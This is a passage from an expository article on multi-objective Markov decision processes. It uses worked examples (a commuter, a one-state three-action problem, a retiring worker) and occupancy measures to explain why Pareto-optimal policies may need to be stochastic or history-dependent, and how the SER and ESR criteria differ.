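# Why Pareto-optimal policies in multi-objective Markov decision processes may need to be stochastic or history-dependent

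## What does it mean for a policy to be best when there are several rewards?

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain environment and collects several kinds of reward. Planners use it when goals conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir, where storing more water helps irrigation but raises the risk of floods. Most work in planning and in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) is based on the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which has only one kind of reward.

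An agent with a single reward can always do its best by following a fixed rule that names one action for each situation. When there are several rewards, such a rule is often not enough, and the best compromises may require the agent to choose actions at random, change its rule over time, or take into account the reward it has already collected. Which of these it needs depends on what "best" means, which can reasonably be defined in more than one way.

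### The model

An MDP can describe a commuter's trip to work with a set of states (home, the station, work) and a set of actions (ways of travelling). For each state and action, transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each transition. A starting distribution gives the chance of starting in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps after the start by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less and even an endless run has a finite total.

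The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. If those probabilities also depended on whether the commuter had brought an umbrella, the state would have to include that information.

An MOMDP differs from an MDP only in that the reward at each step is a vector, with one number per objective. This commuter has two objectives, time saved and money saved, and scores both in points against a slow, expensive reference trip.

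| State | Action | Next state | Reward (time, money) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| home | bus | work | (1, 1) |
| home | ride app | work | (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal chance |
| home | train | station | (1, 1) |
| station | taxi | work | (2, −1) |
| station | walk | work | (−1, 2) |

With the ride app, the commuter gets a private car at full price on half of all mornings and a cheap, slow shared van on the other half, and cannot tell in advance which it will be. (A purist would give the car and the van their own states. Nothing here turns on it.)

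The return $\mathbf{G}$ of a run is the discounted sum of its reward vectors:

$$\mathbf{G} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t .$$

The commuter's trip is short and certain to end, so its rewards can be summed without discounting ($\gamma = 1$). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value vector is its expected return from the given starting distribution, $\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G} \mid \pi]$. The commuter has four sensible trips. The bus has value vector (1, 1), and the ride app has (2, 2), the average of its two outcomes. The train followed by a taxi has (3, 0), and the train followed by a walk has (0, 3).

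### Pareto dominance

With one reward, any two policies can be ranked by their values, but with several rewards the values are vectors, and some pairs can't be ranked this way. One policy Pareto-dominates another when its value is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The ride app dominates the bus because its value is 2 on both objectives, while the bus's is 1. Neither the ride app nor the train with a taxi dominates the other, because the train with a taxi saves more time and the ride app saves more money.

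A policy is Pareto-optimal when no allowed policy dominates it, so a claim of Pareto optimality is incomplete unless it specifies which policies are allowed. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) includes this in its definition of Pareto optimality *in* a given class of policies. Suppose the commuter's phone breaks and the ride app is no longer available. Among the remaining policies that name one action for each state, the bus is now Pareto-optimal, because neither (3, 0) nor (0, 3) dominates (1, 1), even though the bus's own rewards haven't changed. Conversely, enlarging the class can remove a policy from the Pareto front (the set of Pareto-optimal policies), because a newly allowed policy may dominate it.

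A utility function ranks policies by turning each one's vector of rewards into a single number. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes three situations in which combining the rewards early is a bad idea or doesn't help. The weights may be unknown at planning time, as when a transport system pays for its pollution in credits whose price changes daily. People may be unable to state their weights, as when a committee has to compare a faster train line with a beautiful view. Or the utility function may be known but not be a weighted sum, and the resulting single-number problem is hard to solve. In the first two cases, a planner wants a set of candidate policies to choose from later. If all anyone knows about the utility is that more of each objective is better, the Pareto front is the natural set to offer.

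### Classes of policy

Grand-Clément groups policies into four classes, each containing the one before it. The differences are easier to see if the run is a month of mornings instead of a single trip.

- A deterministic stationary policy names one action for each state and never changes: always the train, then always a taxi.
- A stationary randomised policy gives fixed action probabilities for each state and draws afresh at every step: each morning, the bus with probability 0.3 and the ride app with probability 0.7.
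- A non-stationary policy may also let the choice in a state depend on the time step: the train in the first week, the app after that. Much of the literature calls these Markov policies.
- A history-dependent policy may use anything that happened earlier in the run: a taxi today if the commuter walked yesterday.

The deterministic stationary class is finite, with $|A|^{|S|}$ members when there are $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions available in each. The commuter has three choices at home and two at the station, which gives six rules but only four different trips, because someone who takes the bus makes no decision at the station. The other classes are infinite whenever there is a real choice to make.

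Whether a policy is random is separate from whether it changes over time. A commuter who strictly alternates between bus and app follows a policy that is deterministic but non-stationary, so requiring a policy to be deterministic does not by itself make it stationary.

Another way to randomise is to use a mixture policy, which draws one of several deterministic policies at the start and follows it to the end. For example, the commuter flips a coin on the first of the month and then either takes the app every morning or never takes it. If the mixture policy draws $\pi_i$ with probability $p_i$, its value vector is the weighted average $\sum_i p_i \mathbf{V}^{\pi_i}$.

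Simpler classes of policies have practical advantages. A history-dependent policy may need a record of everything that has happened so far. A randomised policy may be hard to justify to the people it affects, as in Grand-Clément's example of a hospital where a random number generator helps to pick the treatment. Conveniently, the smallest class is always enough when there is only one reward.

### Why one reward needs only a fixed rule

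In an MDP with finite sets of states and actions, where the objective is a discounted sum of a single reward, some deterministic stationary policy does at least as well as every other policy, including randomised and history-dependent ones. Grand-Clément calls this the fundamental theorem of MDPs.

Suppose the commuter values only time, and work backwards. At the station a taxi is worth 2 and walking −1, so the station is worth 2 to someone who chooses well there. At home the bus is worth 1 and the ride app is worth 2 on average. The train is worth its own 1 plus the 2 waiting at the station, which makes 3. The best rule is train, then taxi. Could a coin help? Flipping between the app and the train gives an average of 2 and 3, which is 2.5. In general, if action $a$ is worth $q(a)$ and the policy takes it with probability $p(a)$, then

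$$\sum_a p(a)\, q(a) \le \max_a q(a).$$

*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) explains that randomisation doesn't help when there is only one reward, because an average never exceeds the largest number in it.

Working backwards needs an end to start from. When states can recur for ever, the Bellman equation takes over. It requires the best value of each state to agree with the best values of the states that may follow:

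$$v^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v^*(s')\bigr].$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$. The equation has exactly one solution. If two guesses at $v^*$ differ by at most $\delta$ in any state, applying the right-hand side to both gives results that differ by at most $\gamma\delta$, so repeating this shrinks the difference towards zero. A deterministic, stationary rule that picks a maximising action in each state attains $v^*$.

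A history-dependent policy cannot do better than $v^*$ either. Suppose the agent reaches state $s$ after some history, acts once more under such a policy, and then stops, receiving $v^*$ of the next state as a final reward. Its expected total is an average of the quantities inside the maximum above, so it is at most $v^*(s)$. The history can affect the weights in this average but not the quantities themselves, because rewards and transitions depend only on the present state and action. Applying the same bound at each earlier step shows that following the policy for $n$ steps and then receiving the final reward yields at most $v^*$ of the starting state. As $n$ grows, the factor $\gamma^n$ shrinks the final reward's contribution to zero, so the policy's own value is also at most $v^*$ of the starting state.

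*Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) contains a machine-checked version for finite discounted MDPs. That version assumes stationary policies, so it does not cover the step about memory.

With a fixed deadline, the best move in a state may be different with five minutes left than with an hour left, even when there is only one reward. Grand-Clément gives every period its own copy of the states, which makes time part of the state, so fixed rules are enough again. The commuter's trip already has this form, since nobody passes through the station twice.

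The theorem also guarantees that the same policy is best from every starting state. With several rewards, this can fail. Roijers and colleagues note that whether a policy belongs among the candidates can depend on the starting distribution. Feinstein and colleagues show that picking an attainable vector separately for each starting state can yield a collection that no single policy produces.

### Weighted sums inherit the result

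The simplest utility function is linear. It multiplies each objective by a weight and adds up, $u(\mathbf{V}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}$. Since weighting distributes over addition, and expectation does too,

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t)\Bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the value of an ordinary MDP with the same states, actions and transitions, whose reward at each step is the single number $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t$. So by the theorem, for every choice of weights, some deterministic stationary policy is best among all policies.

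If the commuter puts a weight of 0.7 on time and 0.3 on money, then at the station a taxi is worth 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1 and walking is worth −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1. At home the bus is worth 1, the app 2, and the train 1 + 1.1 = 2.1. The best rule is to take the train and then a taxi, which is worth 0.1 more than the app. The app is best when the weight on time is between one third and two thirds, and taking the train and then walking is best when it is below one third, so the bus is never best.

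When all weights are positive, a policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal among all policies, including stochastic and history-dependent ones, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. Some deterministic stationary policy reaches this maximum, so every MOMDP has at least one deterministic stationary policy that no other policy dominates. However, such policies may not cover all the compromises someone might want.

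The argument depends entirely on the distributive step, which fails if the utility is the smaller of the two objectives instead of their weighted sum. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) uses this utility to express fairness between objectives. The rewards (4, 0) and (0, 4) each have a minimum of 0, so their minimums add up to 0, but their sum, (4, 4), has a minimum of 4. Rewarding each step with $\min(\mathbf{r}_t)$ therefore doesn't reproduce the utility of the total reward, and the theorem can fail for utilities like this one.

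### Utility of the average, or average utility

A utility that is not linear also forces a choice about when to apply it. The scalarised expected return (SER) averages over runs first:

$$\text{SER:}\quad u\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\bigr).$$

The expected scalarised return (ESR) applies the utility to the return of each run and averages afterwards:

$$\text{ESR:}\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(\mathbf{G})\bigr].$$

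For a weighted sum, the two numbers are equal, by the same distributive step as before. For the minimum, they can differ widely, as they do in the ride app example, which has two outcomes. In this table, "equal weights" means a weight of one half on each objective.

| Trip | Value vector | Equal weights, SER | Equal weights, ESR | Minimum, SER | Minimum, ESR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
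| bus | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ride app | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| train, taxi | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| train, walk | (0, 3) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over many mornings, the app saves 2 points of time and 2 of money, and the minimum of those is 2. But on any single morning the commuter gets either (4, 0) or (0, 4), so the minimum is always 0. The app is therefore the best trip under SER, while the bus is best under ESR. Roijers and colleagues give a similar example in which the utility is the product of the two objectives. One action leads to (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal chance, and another always leads to (1, 1). The first action is better under SER and the second under ESR.

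The minimum is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the utility of an average is at least the average of the utilities. Variation between runs can therefore lower the ESR score relative to the SER score, but never raise it. With a convex utility, such as the larger of the two objectives, variation can raise the ESR score relative to the SER score, but never lower it.

The bus is best under ESR even though it is the only trip that another trip Pareto-dominates. This can happen because Pareto dominance compares value vectors, which are averages over runs, while ESR takes the whole distribution of returns into account, so a policy with a worse average can be best. Pareto dominance fits SER instead. If utility rises strictly whenever one objective improves and none gets worse, then a policy that is best under SER is Pareto-optimal. The minimum doesn't meet this condition, because it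 can stay the same when one objective improves. In a case from Grand-Clément, (1, 1) and (1, 2) tie for the best minimum although (1, 2) dominates. Under ESR, the past can also matter, because the best action may depend on the reward already collected in the same run.

### Which criterion fits

The choice between SER and ESR depends on who receives the returns and how often. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, describe a company that processes large numbers of videos every day. SER suits this company because it cares about average power consumption, throughput and latency, so a good job can make up for an earlier bad one. ESR suits a patient who undergoes a treatment once, because a good average over other patients doesn't compensate for that patient's bad outcome. Roijers and colleagues add that even a policy that runs thousands of times calls for ESR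 if each run serves a different person, because nobody accumulates returns over several runs.

Either SER or ESR can be appropriate for the same activity. Hayes and colleagues consider a commuter whose employer is relaxed about starting times, so that early days make up for late ones, and another whose employer fines every late arrival. SER is appropriate for the first commuter and ESR for the second, even though they travel on identical roads.

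Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on MOMDPs under ESR when they wrote their survey, although they thought ESR suited many real problems better. Five years later, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) still reported that multi-objective learning algorithms typically optimise the utility of the expected return. In 2021, Hayes and colleagues found ESR neglected in reinforcement learning, although it was the usual choice in the game-theory literature.

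A utility can also be applied to each step's reward vector before the rewards are added up, which Mertens and colleagues call the return of scalarised rewards. Each step then yields a single number, so the problem is an ordinary MDP again and a fixed rule suffices, even if the utility is nonlinear. This criterion makes sense when the harm or benefit is immediate. In their example of a workplace with toxic substances, a high dose in one day injures a worker at once, which corresponds to the per-step criterion. A moderate total over a month causes a different kind of damage, which corresponds to ESR, and a small average dose over years also causes damage, which corresponds to SER. A responsible employer has to account for all three effects in the same schedule.

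## How can a fixed rule that looks Pareto-optimal be beaten?

A user who cares about average returns over many runs (SER) judges a policy only by its value vector. A deterministic stationary policy can be Pareto-optimal among policies of its kind and still be dominated by one that changes over time or chooses actions randomly. A single-state MDP with an infinite discounted horizon is enough to show this.

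### Three actions in one state

The standard example has one state and three actions, which pay (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Every action leads back to the same state. Roijers and colleagues adapted it from *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (White, 1982). *Divide and Conquer* (2024), which presents a method for learning Pareto fronts, turns the first two actions into a story about an agent that either collects a package, for (3, 0), or delivers one, for (0, 3). (Nothing in the model stops the agent from delivering packages that it never collected.)

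With one state, there are only three fixed rules, one per action. Repeating an action forever multiplies its reward by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The three value vectors are (30, 0), (0, 30) and (10, 10). None dominates another, so a planner who considered only fixed rules would put all three on the Pareto front.

Now let the agent alternate between the first two actions, starting with the first. Over two steps this earns (3, 3) before discounting, while taking the third action twice earns (2, 2). Discounting eats into the advantage on the second objective, whose reward always arrives a step late. The value vector is

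$$\left(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\ \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right),$$

or about (15.8, 14.2) at a discount factor of 0.9. Both numbers are above 10, so alternation dominates the third rule. A fair coin does so too. If the agent flips it at every step to choose between the first two actions, it earns (1.5, 1.5) per step on average, and its value vector is (15, 15).

According to Roijers and colleagues, White's theorem shows that a deterministic non-stationary policy can dominate a deterministic stationary one, even if no other deterministic stationary policy does. They add that the argument also works for runs of fixed length and for average reward per step. Hayes and colleagues conclude that if the utility is unknown and possibly nonlinear, and only deterministic policies are acceptable, the candidates must include non-stationary ones.

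On a graph with the first objective on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the value vectors of the first two fixed rules are at (30, 0) and (0, 30). The third rule's vector, at (10, 10), lies well below the straight line joining them. The points that dominate it are above it, to its right, or both, and they include the middle third of the line, from (10, 20) to (20, 10).

Any policy that never takes the third action lands on the line, because each step adds 3, before discounting, to the sum of the two objectives. The coin lands exactly in the middle, and alternation lands close to it. An uneven coin also dominates the third rule if it gives each of the first two actions a probability of at least one third.

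This is consistent with the theorem that, for any weighted sum, some fixed rule is best. With any weights that add up to 1, the third rule is worth 10 and the better of the other two is worth at least 15, so no user with a weighted sum would pick the third rule. It looked Pareto-optimal only because no fixed rule has a value vector near the middle of the line.

### Where the threshold really lies

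Roijers and colleagues say that alternation dominates the third rule when the discount factor is above 0.5. The second objective is the one that could fall short, and it holds up when

$$\frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, when } 3\gamma \ge 1+\gamma, \text{ or } \gamma \ge \tfrac12 .$$

At exactly one half, alternation still dominates, with (4, 2) against (2, 2). Below one half, other deterministic sequences can still beat the third rule, because the threshold applies only to alternation, which is one of infinitely many sequences.

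Suppose the agent instead takes the first action once and the second ever after. The value vector is

$$\left(3,\ \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The first number is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ when $\gamma \le 2/3$, and the second is at least that large when $\gamma \ge 1/3$. So this sequence dominates the third rule for every discount factor from 1/3 to 2/3. At $\gamma = 0.4$, the sequence gives (3, 2), while the third rule gives about (1.67, 1.67). Alternation doesn't dominate the third rule at that discount factor because its second number is only about 1.43.

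A low discount factor puts most of the weight on the first few steps. At 0.4, the first step carries 60% of the weight and all later steps carry 40%. Each objective needs at least a third of the weight to match the third rule, because the first two actions give a reward of 3 where the third gives 1. Using the first step for one objective and all later steps for the other meets this requirement for both. Alternating gives some of the later steps to the first objective, which leaves the second with less than 29% of the weight.

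| Discount factor | Always the third | Alternate | First once, then second | Fair coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | (1.25, 1.25) | (3.13, 0.63) | (3, 0.75) | (1.88, 1.88) |
| 0.4 | (1.67, 1.67) | (3.57, 1.43) | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| 0.6 | (2.5, 2.5) | (4.69, 2.81) | (3, 4.5) | (3.75, 3.75) |
| 0.9 | (10, 10) | (15.79, 14.21) | (3, 27) | (15, 15) |

Between them, the two sequences dominate the third rule at every discount factor from one third upwards. Below one third, no deterministic sequence does. To see why, take any sequence other than the third action for ever, and look at the first step where it departs from the third action. Say it takes the first action there. On the second objective it then earns 0 instead of 1. At each later step it can earn at most 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2, and these gains, discounted back to the step of the departure, add up to at most

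$$2(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

When $\gamma < 1/3$, this is less than 1, so the sequence never makes up the loss and ends below the third rule on the second objective. If the sequence switches to the second action instead, the same argument applies to the first objective.

Memory doesn't help a deterministic policy here. With only one state and no randomness, even a policy that remembers everything produces a single predictable sequence of actions, and the argument covers every such sequence.

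The coin, by contrast, dominates the third rule at every discount factor, even at zero, where only the first step counts. At every step, it earns an average of 1.5 on each objective, while the third rule earns 1. So with a discount factor of 0.2, "always take the third action" is Pareto-optimal among all deterministic policies but not among all policies.

### One choice that settles everything

In the one-state example, a sequence of actions can beat a fixed rule because the agent can change its choice at every step. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, 2006) gives an example where only the first choice matters. The agent starts in a state with two actions, neither of which gives an immediate reward. One leads to a state that gives a reward of (1, 0) at every step, and the other to a state that gives (0, 1) at every step, in both cases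 forever. Both actions are still available in those states, but they have the same effect.

The rewards begin one step late, so the two possible choices have the value vectors

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},\ 0\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(0,\ \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the two value vectors are (9, 0) and (0, 9). A deterministic policy can reach no others, even if it uses history, because only the choice at the start affects the outcome, and there is no history yet at that point. A policy that flips a fair coin at the start has the value vector (4.5, 4.5). If the policy instead takes the action worth (9, 0) with probability $x$, its value vector is $(9x,\ 9(1-x))$, so the agent can reach every point on the line between the two extremes by changing $x$.

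All these policies are Pareto-optimal because the two values add up to 9 whatever the agent does, so a policy that is better on one objective must be worse on the other. As Chatterjee and colleagues point out, there can therefore be uncountably many Pareto-optimal value vectors, but the deterministic policies in this example reach only two.

Flipping a coin never helps when there is only one reward. Feinstein and colleagues, who restate the example with costs instead of rewards, attribute the difference to Pareto dominance being only a partial order. The average of two vectors may be incomparable with both. For example, (4.5, 4.5), the average of (9, 0) and (0, 9), is better than each of them on one objective and worse on the other.

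### Being dominated and leaving gaps

The two examples show different failures. In the one-state example, the coin dominates the fixed rule "always the third", so anyone whose utility rises when one objective improves and the other gets no worse should drop that rule once the coin is available. In the example of Chatterjee and colleagues, both fixed rules remain Pareto-optimal in every class of policies, so a planner is right to keep them, but the list of fixed rules leaves out trade-offs that some users would prefer.

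The one-state example also has the second failure, since the fixed rules miss every trade-off on the line between (30, 0) and (0, 30). Without the third action, this is the only failure left, as in the *Divide and Conquer* version, where the agent can only collect or deliver. Neither "always collect" nor "always deliver" is dominated, and alternating between them adds a new trade-off. *Divide and Conquer* credits White with proving that memory enlarges the set of Pareto-optimal policies in this way, but his theorem also implies that a fixed rule that looks Pareto-optimal may have to be discarded.

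Whether filling the gaps in a Pareto front requires stochastic policies depends on the problem. Mertens and colleagues write that deterministic policies give the corners of the front and that stochastic policies are required to fill the spaces between them, which is true of the single-choice example. In a one-state problem with repeated choices, a deterministic sequence of actions can fill at least part of the gap. *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (2020) considers one state with rewards (0, 1) and (1, 0) and a discount factor of one half, so each step counts half as much as the one before, like the digits of a binary fraction. The two fixed rules reach only the ends of the front, but by varying the sequence of actions the agent can reach infinitely many undominated value vectors.

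In other problems, a deterministic policy must remember earlier states to achieve some Pareto-optimal values. *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (Mifrani, 2023) examines a problem with two states, two actions and three decisions, in which the next state is random. A search through all 64 deterministic policies that depend only on the state and the time step finds six Pareto-optimal value vectors. If the policies may also remember earlier states, there are thirteen, including the original six. Every policy that was Pareto-optimal in the smaller class therefore remains so, but no policy in that class achieves the other seven vectors.

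Mifrani mainly wanted to correct a different theorem in White's paper. That theorem gives a recursive equation that was supposed to produce the Pareto-optimal values of policies that depend on the state and the time step. In this problem the equation produces all thirteen vectors, including some that no such policy can attain. The correction does not affect the one-state example, because anyone can check its values by hand.

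### A user who wants both objectives

Both failures matter to a user whose utility is the smaller of the two values. The table gives this utility under SER, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Problem | Best fixed rule | Best deterministic policy found above | Fair coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One state, three actions | 10 | 14.2 (alternation) | 15 |
| A single choice | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

In the first problem, a user who sees only fixed rules picks "always the third", which the coin dominates, and gives up a third of the available utility. In the second, the user can choose between two Pareto-optimal rules, but both are worthless to them. Comparing the fixed rules more carefully would not help, because the policy this user needs is not among them. No policy can beat the coin in either problem, because the two values add up to at most 30 in the first and 9 in the second, so the smaller value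 is at most 15 and 4.5, respectively.

Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with some of both. The owner prefers the mixed site, partly to satisfy clients with different interests, although it yields so little of each mineral that no weighted sum of the two would favour it. Choosing at random between the two specialised sites, with suitable odds, gives more of both minerals on average, so it is better if only average yields matter. An owner who needs some of each mineral every time may still have good reason to choose the mixed site.

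The smaller-of-two utility is concave, so under SER the utility of a mixture of two policies is at least the average of their separate utilities. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a search for fair policies should not be limited to deterministic ones. It considers a family of concave utilities that give more weight to the objectives that are doing worse. Some stochastic policy always does at least as well as the best deterministic one, because a deterministic policy is a stochastic policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. The gain can also be strict, as it is in both problems here.

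A user whose utility is the larger of the two values gains nothing from a coin. In the one-state problem, "always the first" gives them a utility of 30, and the coin gives only 15. A user whose utility is a weighted sum of the values doesn't need a coin either.

For the user who wants both objectives, the coin's advantage in the single-choice problem depends on SER, as the ride app's did for the commuter. Every run of that problem ends with either (9, 0) or (0, 9), so under ESR the coin gives this user zero utility, the same as either fixed rule.

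## Which trade-offs can be reached on average, and how much randomness do they take?

The examples so far were small enough to find the reachable value vectors by inspection. For larger problems, the standard tool is a count of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If the states and actions are finite and all objectives share one discount factor, these counts describe exactly which trade-offs can be reached on average, and SER depends only on those averages.

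### Counting discounted visits

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that it takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

A visit $t$ steps after the start counts as $\gamma^t$, just as a reward does. Take a worker who decides every year whether to carry on working or to retire for good. A year of work gives one unit of income, and a year of retirement gives one unit of leisure. The year in which the worker retires gives neither (there is a lot of paperwork). With a discount factor of 0.9, three deterministic policies have these counts:

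| Policy | Carry on | Retire | Be retired | Value vector (income, leisure) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never retire | 10 | 0 | 0 | (10, 0) |
| Retire at once | 0 | 1 | 9 | (0, 9) |
| Retire after six years | 4.69 | 0.53 | 4.78 | (4.69, 4.78) |

To get the value vector, multiply each count by the reward it brings and add up. If $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ is the expected reward vector for taking $a$ in $s$, then

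$$\mathbf{V} = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, \mathbf{r}(s,a).$$

The value vector is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) points out that two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value for every reward function.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because an agent can only act in a state that it has reached. If $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, the counts satisfy one flow equation for each state:

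$$\sum_{a} x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a).$$

The left-hand side counts all visits to $s'$. Each visit either happens at the start or follows a visit to some state one step earlier, in which case it counts for $\gamma$ times as much as that earlier visit. For the worker who retires at once, the retired state has a count of 9 on the left. The right-hand side is also 9, because the worker has no chance of starting out retired and $0.9 \times (1 + 9) = 9$, where the 1 counts the year of retiring and the 9 counts the years of being retired.

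The flow equations hold for every policy, including randomised and history-dependent ones, because the Markov assumption applies no matter how the policy chooses its actions. Adding the equations for all states shows that the counts always sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here.

### Replacing memory with a coin

For any policy, however complicated, there is a stationary randomised policy with the same value vector. It takes each action with the share that the action had among the original policy's discounted visits to the state:

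$$\pi_x(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}.$$

In states that the original policy never visits, any action will do.

To prove that the replacement works, write $n(s) = \sum_b x(s,b)$ for the original policy's visits to $s$, so that $x(s,a) = n(s)\,\pi_x(a \mid s)$. Substituting this into the flow equations gives

$$n(s') = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s} n(s)\, P_x(s' \mid s), \qquad P_x(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_x(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

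The replacement has visit counts of its own, $m(s)$. They satisfy exactly the same equations, because the flow equations hold for every policy and this one chooses actions with the probabilities $\pi_x$. Subtracting one set of equations from the other, the difference $d = n - m$ satisfies

$$d(s') = \gamma \sum_s d(s)\, P_x(s' \mid s), \quad\text{so}\quad \sum_{s'} |d(s')| \le \gamma \sum_s |d(s)|.$$

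Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the last inequality holds only if $d$ is zero everywhere. The two policies therefore visit each state equally often. They also take each action there equally often, so they have the same occupancy measure and value vector.

The proof works however the original policy chose its actions, so under SER a policy that can randomise gains nothing from memory. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove the corresponding result for average cost per step, assuming that every stationary policy eventually settles into the same kind of long-run behaviour wherever it starts.

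A worker who retires after exactly six years has to keep track of the years. The replacement policy avoids this by retiring each year with probability 0.53/5.22, or about 10%, and it has the same value vector, (4.69, 4.78). In the one-state example with a discount factor of 0.9, alternation takes the first action 5.26 times and the second 4.74 times in discounted terms. Choosing the first action with probability 0.526 at every step therefore gives exactly the same value vector, about (15.8, 14.2). In Mifrani's problem, deterministic policies could reach seven Pareto-optimal vectors only by remembering earlier states. Randomised policies that depend only on the state and the time step can reach them too.

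The two workers have the same averages, but the first always retires after six years, while the second may retire in the first year or work for decades. Someone who cares about each run's return (ESR) may have good reason to prefer one to the other.

The replacement also depends on the starting distribution, because the visit counts do, so the two policies may have different values from a different start. It also relies on the objectives sharing a discount factor. With two factors, a policy has two occupancy measures, and a single set of action probabilities may be unable to match both.

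### The shape of the achievable set

The same proof shows that any non-negative solution of the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, namely the one given by the formula. The occupancy measures are therefore the solutions of finitely many linear equations and inequalities, and the entries of every solution have the same total. This makes the set of occupancy measures a convex polytope, the generalisation of a polygon without dents to any number of dimensions. The achievable set of value vectors is a linear image of this polytope, so it is also a convex polytope.

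According to Denardo and colleagues, the corners of the set of occupancy measures are exactly those of the deterministic stationary policies. One can see why by counting equations. If $x$ has more positive entries than there are independent equations, one can shift those entries slightly in some direction, and in the opposite direction, without breaking any equation. Then $x$ lies in the middle of a line segment in the set, so it isn't a corner. There is one equation for each visited state, so a corner has at most as many positive entries as visited states. Each visited state has at least one positive entry, because the policy must take some action there, so each has exactly one. Conversely, if a deterministic policy's measure were the average of two others, both could use only that policy's actions, so both would be identical to it.

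*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) also proves that deterministic policies attain every corner of the achievable set. But a deterministic policy's value vector can instead lie on a side of the set or inside it. In the one-state example, the achievable set is a triangle with corners at (30, 0), (0, 30) and (10, 10). Its Pareto front is the side from (30, 0) to (0, 30), and always choosing the third action gives (10, 10), a corner that is not on the front. A fourth action with zero reward in both objectives would extend the triangle to (0, 0), and (10, 10) would then lie in its interior.

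Mixture policies can reach every point on the line segment between any two value vectors, and some point on that segment dominates a vector below it, such as (10, 10). So under SER, the Pareto front can be non-convex only if randomized policies are excluded, whatever the environment's rewards.

### Why weights cannot pick a point on a flat face

With coins allowed, every Pareto-optimal value vector maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. Take a Pareto-optimal vector $\mathbf{V}$, and among the achievable vectors $\mathbf{y}$ that are at least as good on every objective, look for the one with the largest total $\sum_i y_i$. Nothing dominates $\mathbf{V}$, so the answer is $\mathbf{V}$ itself. This search is a linear program, and the duality theorem for linear programs makes it possible to drop each requirement $y_i \ge V_i$ in return for a bonus $\lambda_i \ge 0$ per unit of $y_i$.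 With suitable bonuses, $\mathbf{V}$ maximises

$$\sum_i (1 + \lambda_i)\, y_i$$

over the whole achievable set. The numbers $1 + \lambda_i$ are the weights.

A planner needs more than weighted sums, because several vectors can maximise the same weighted sum.

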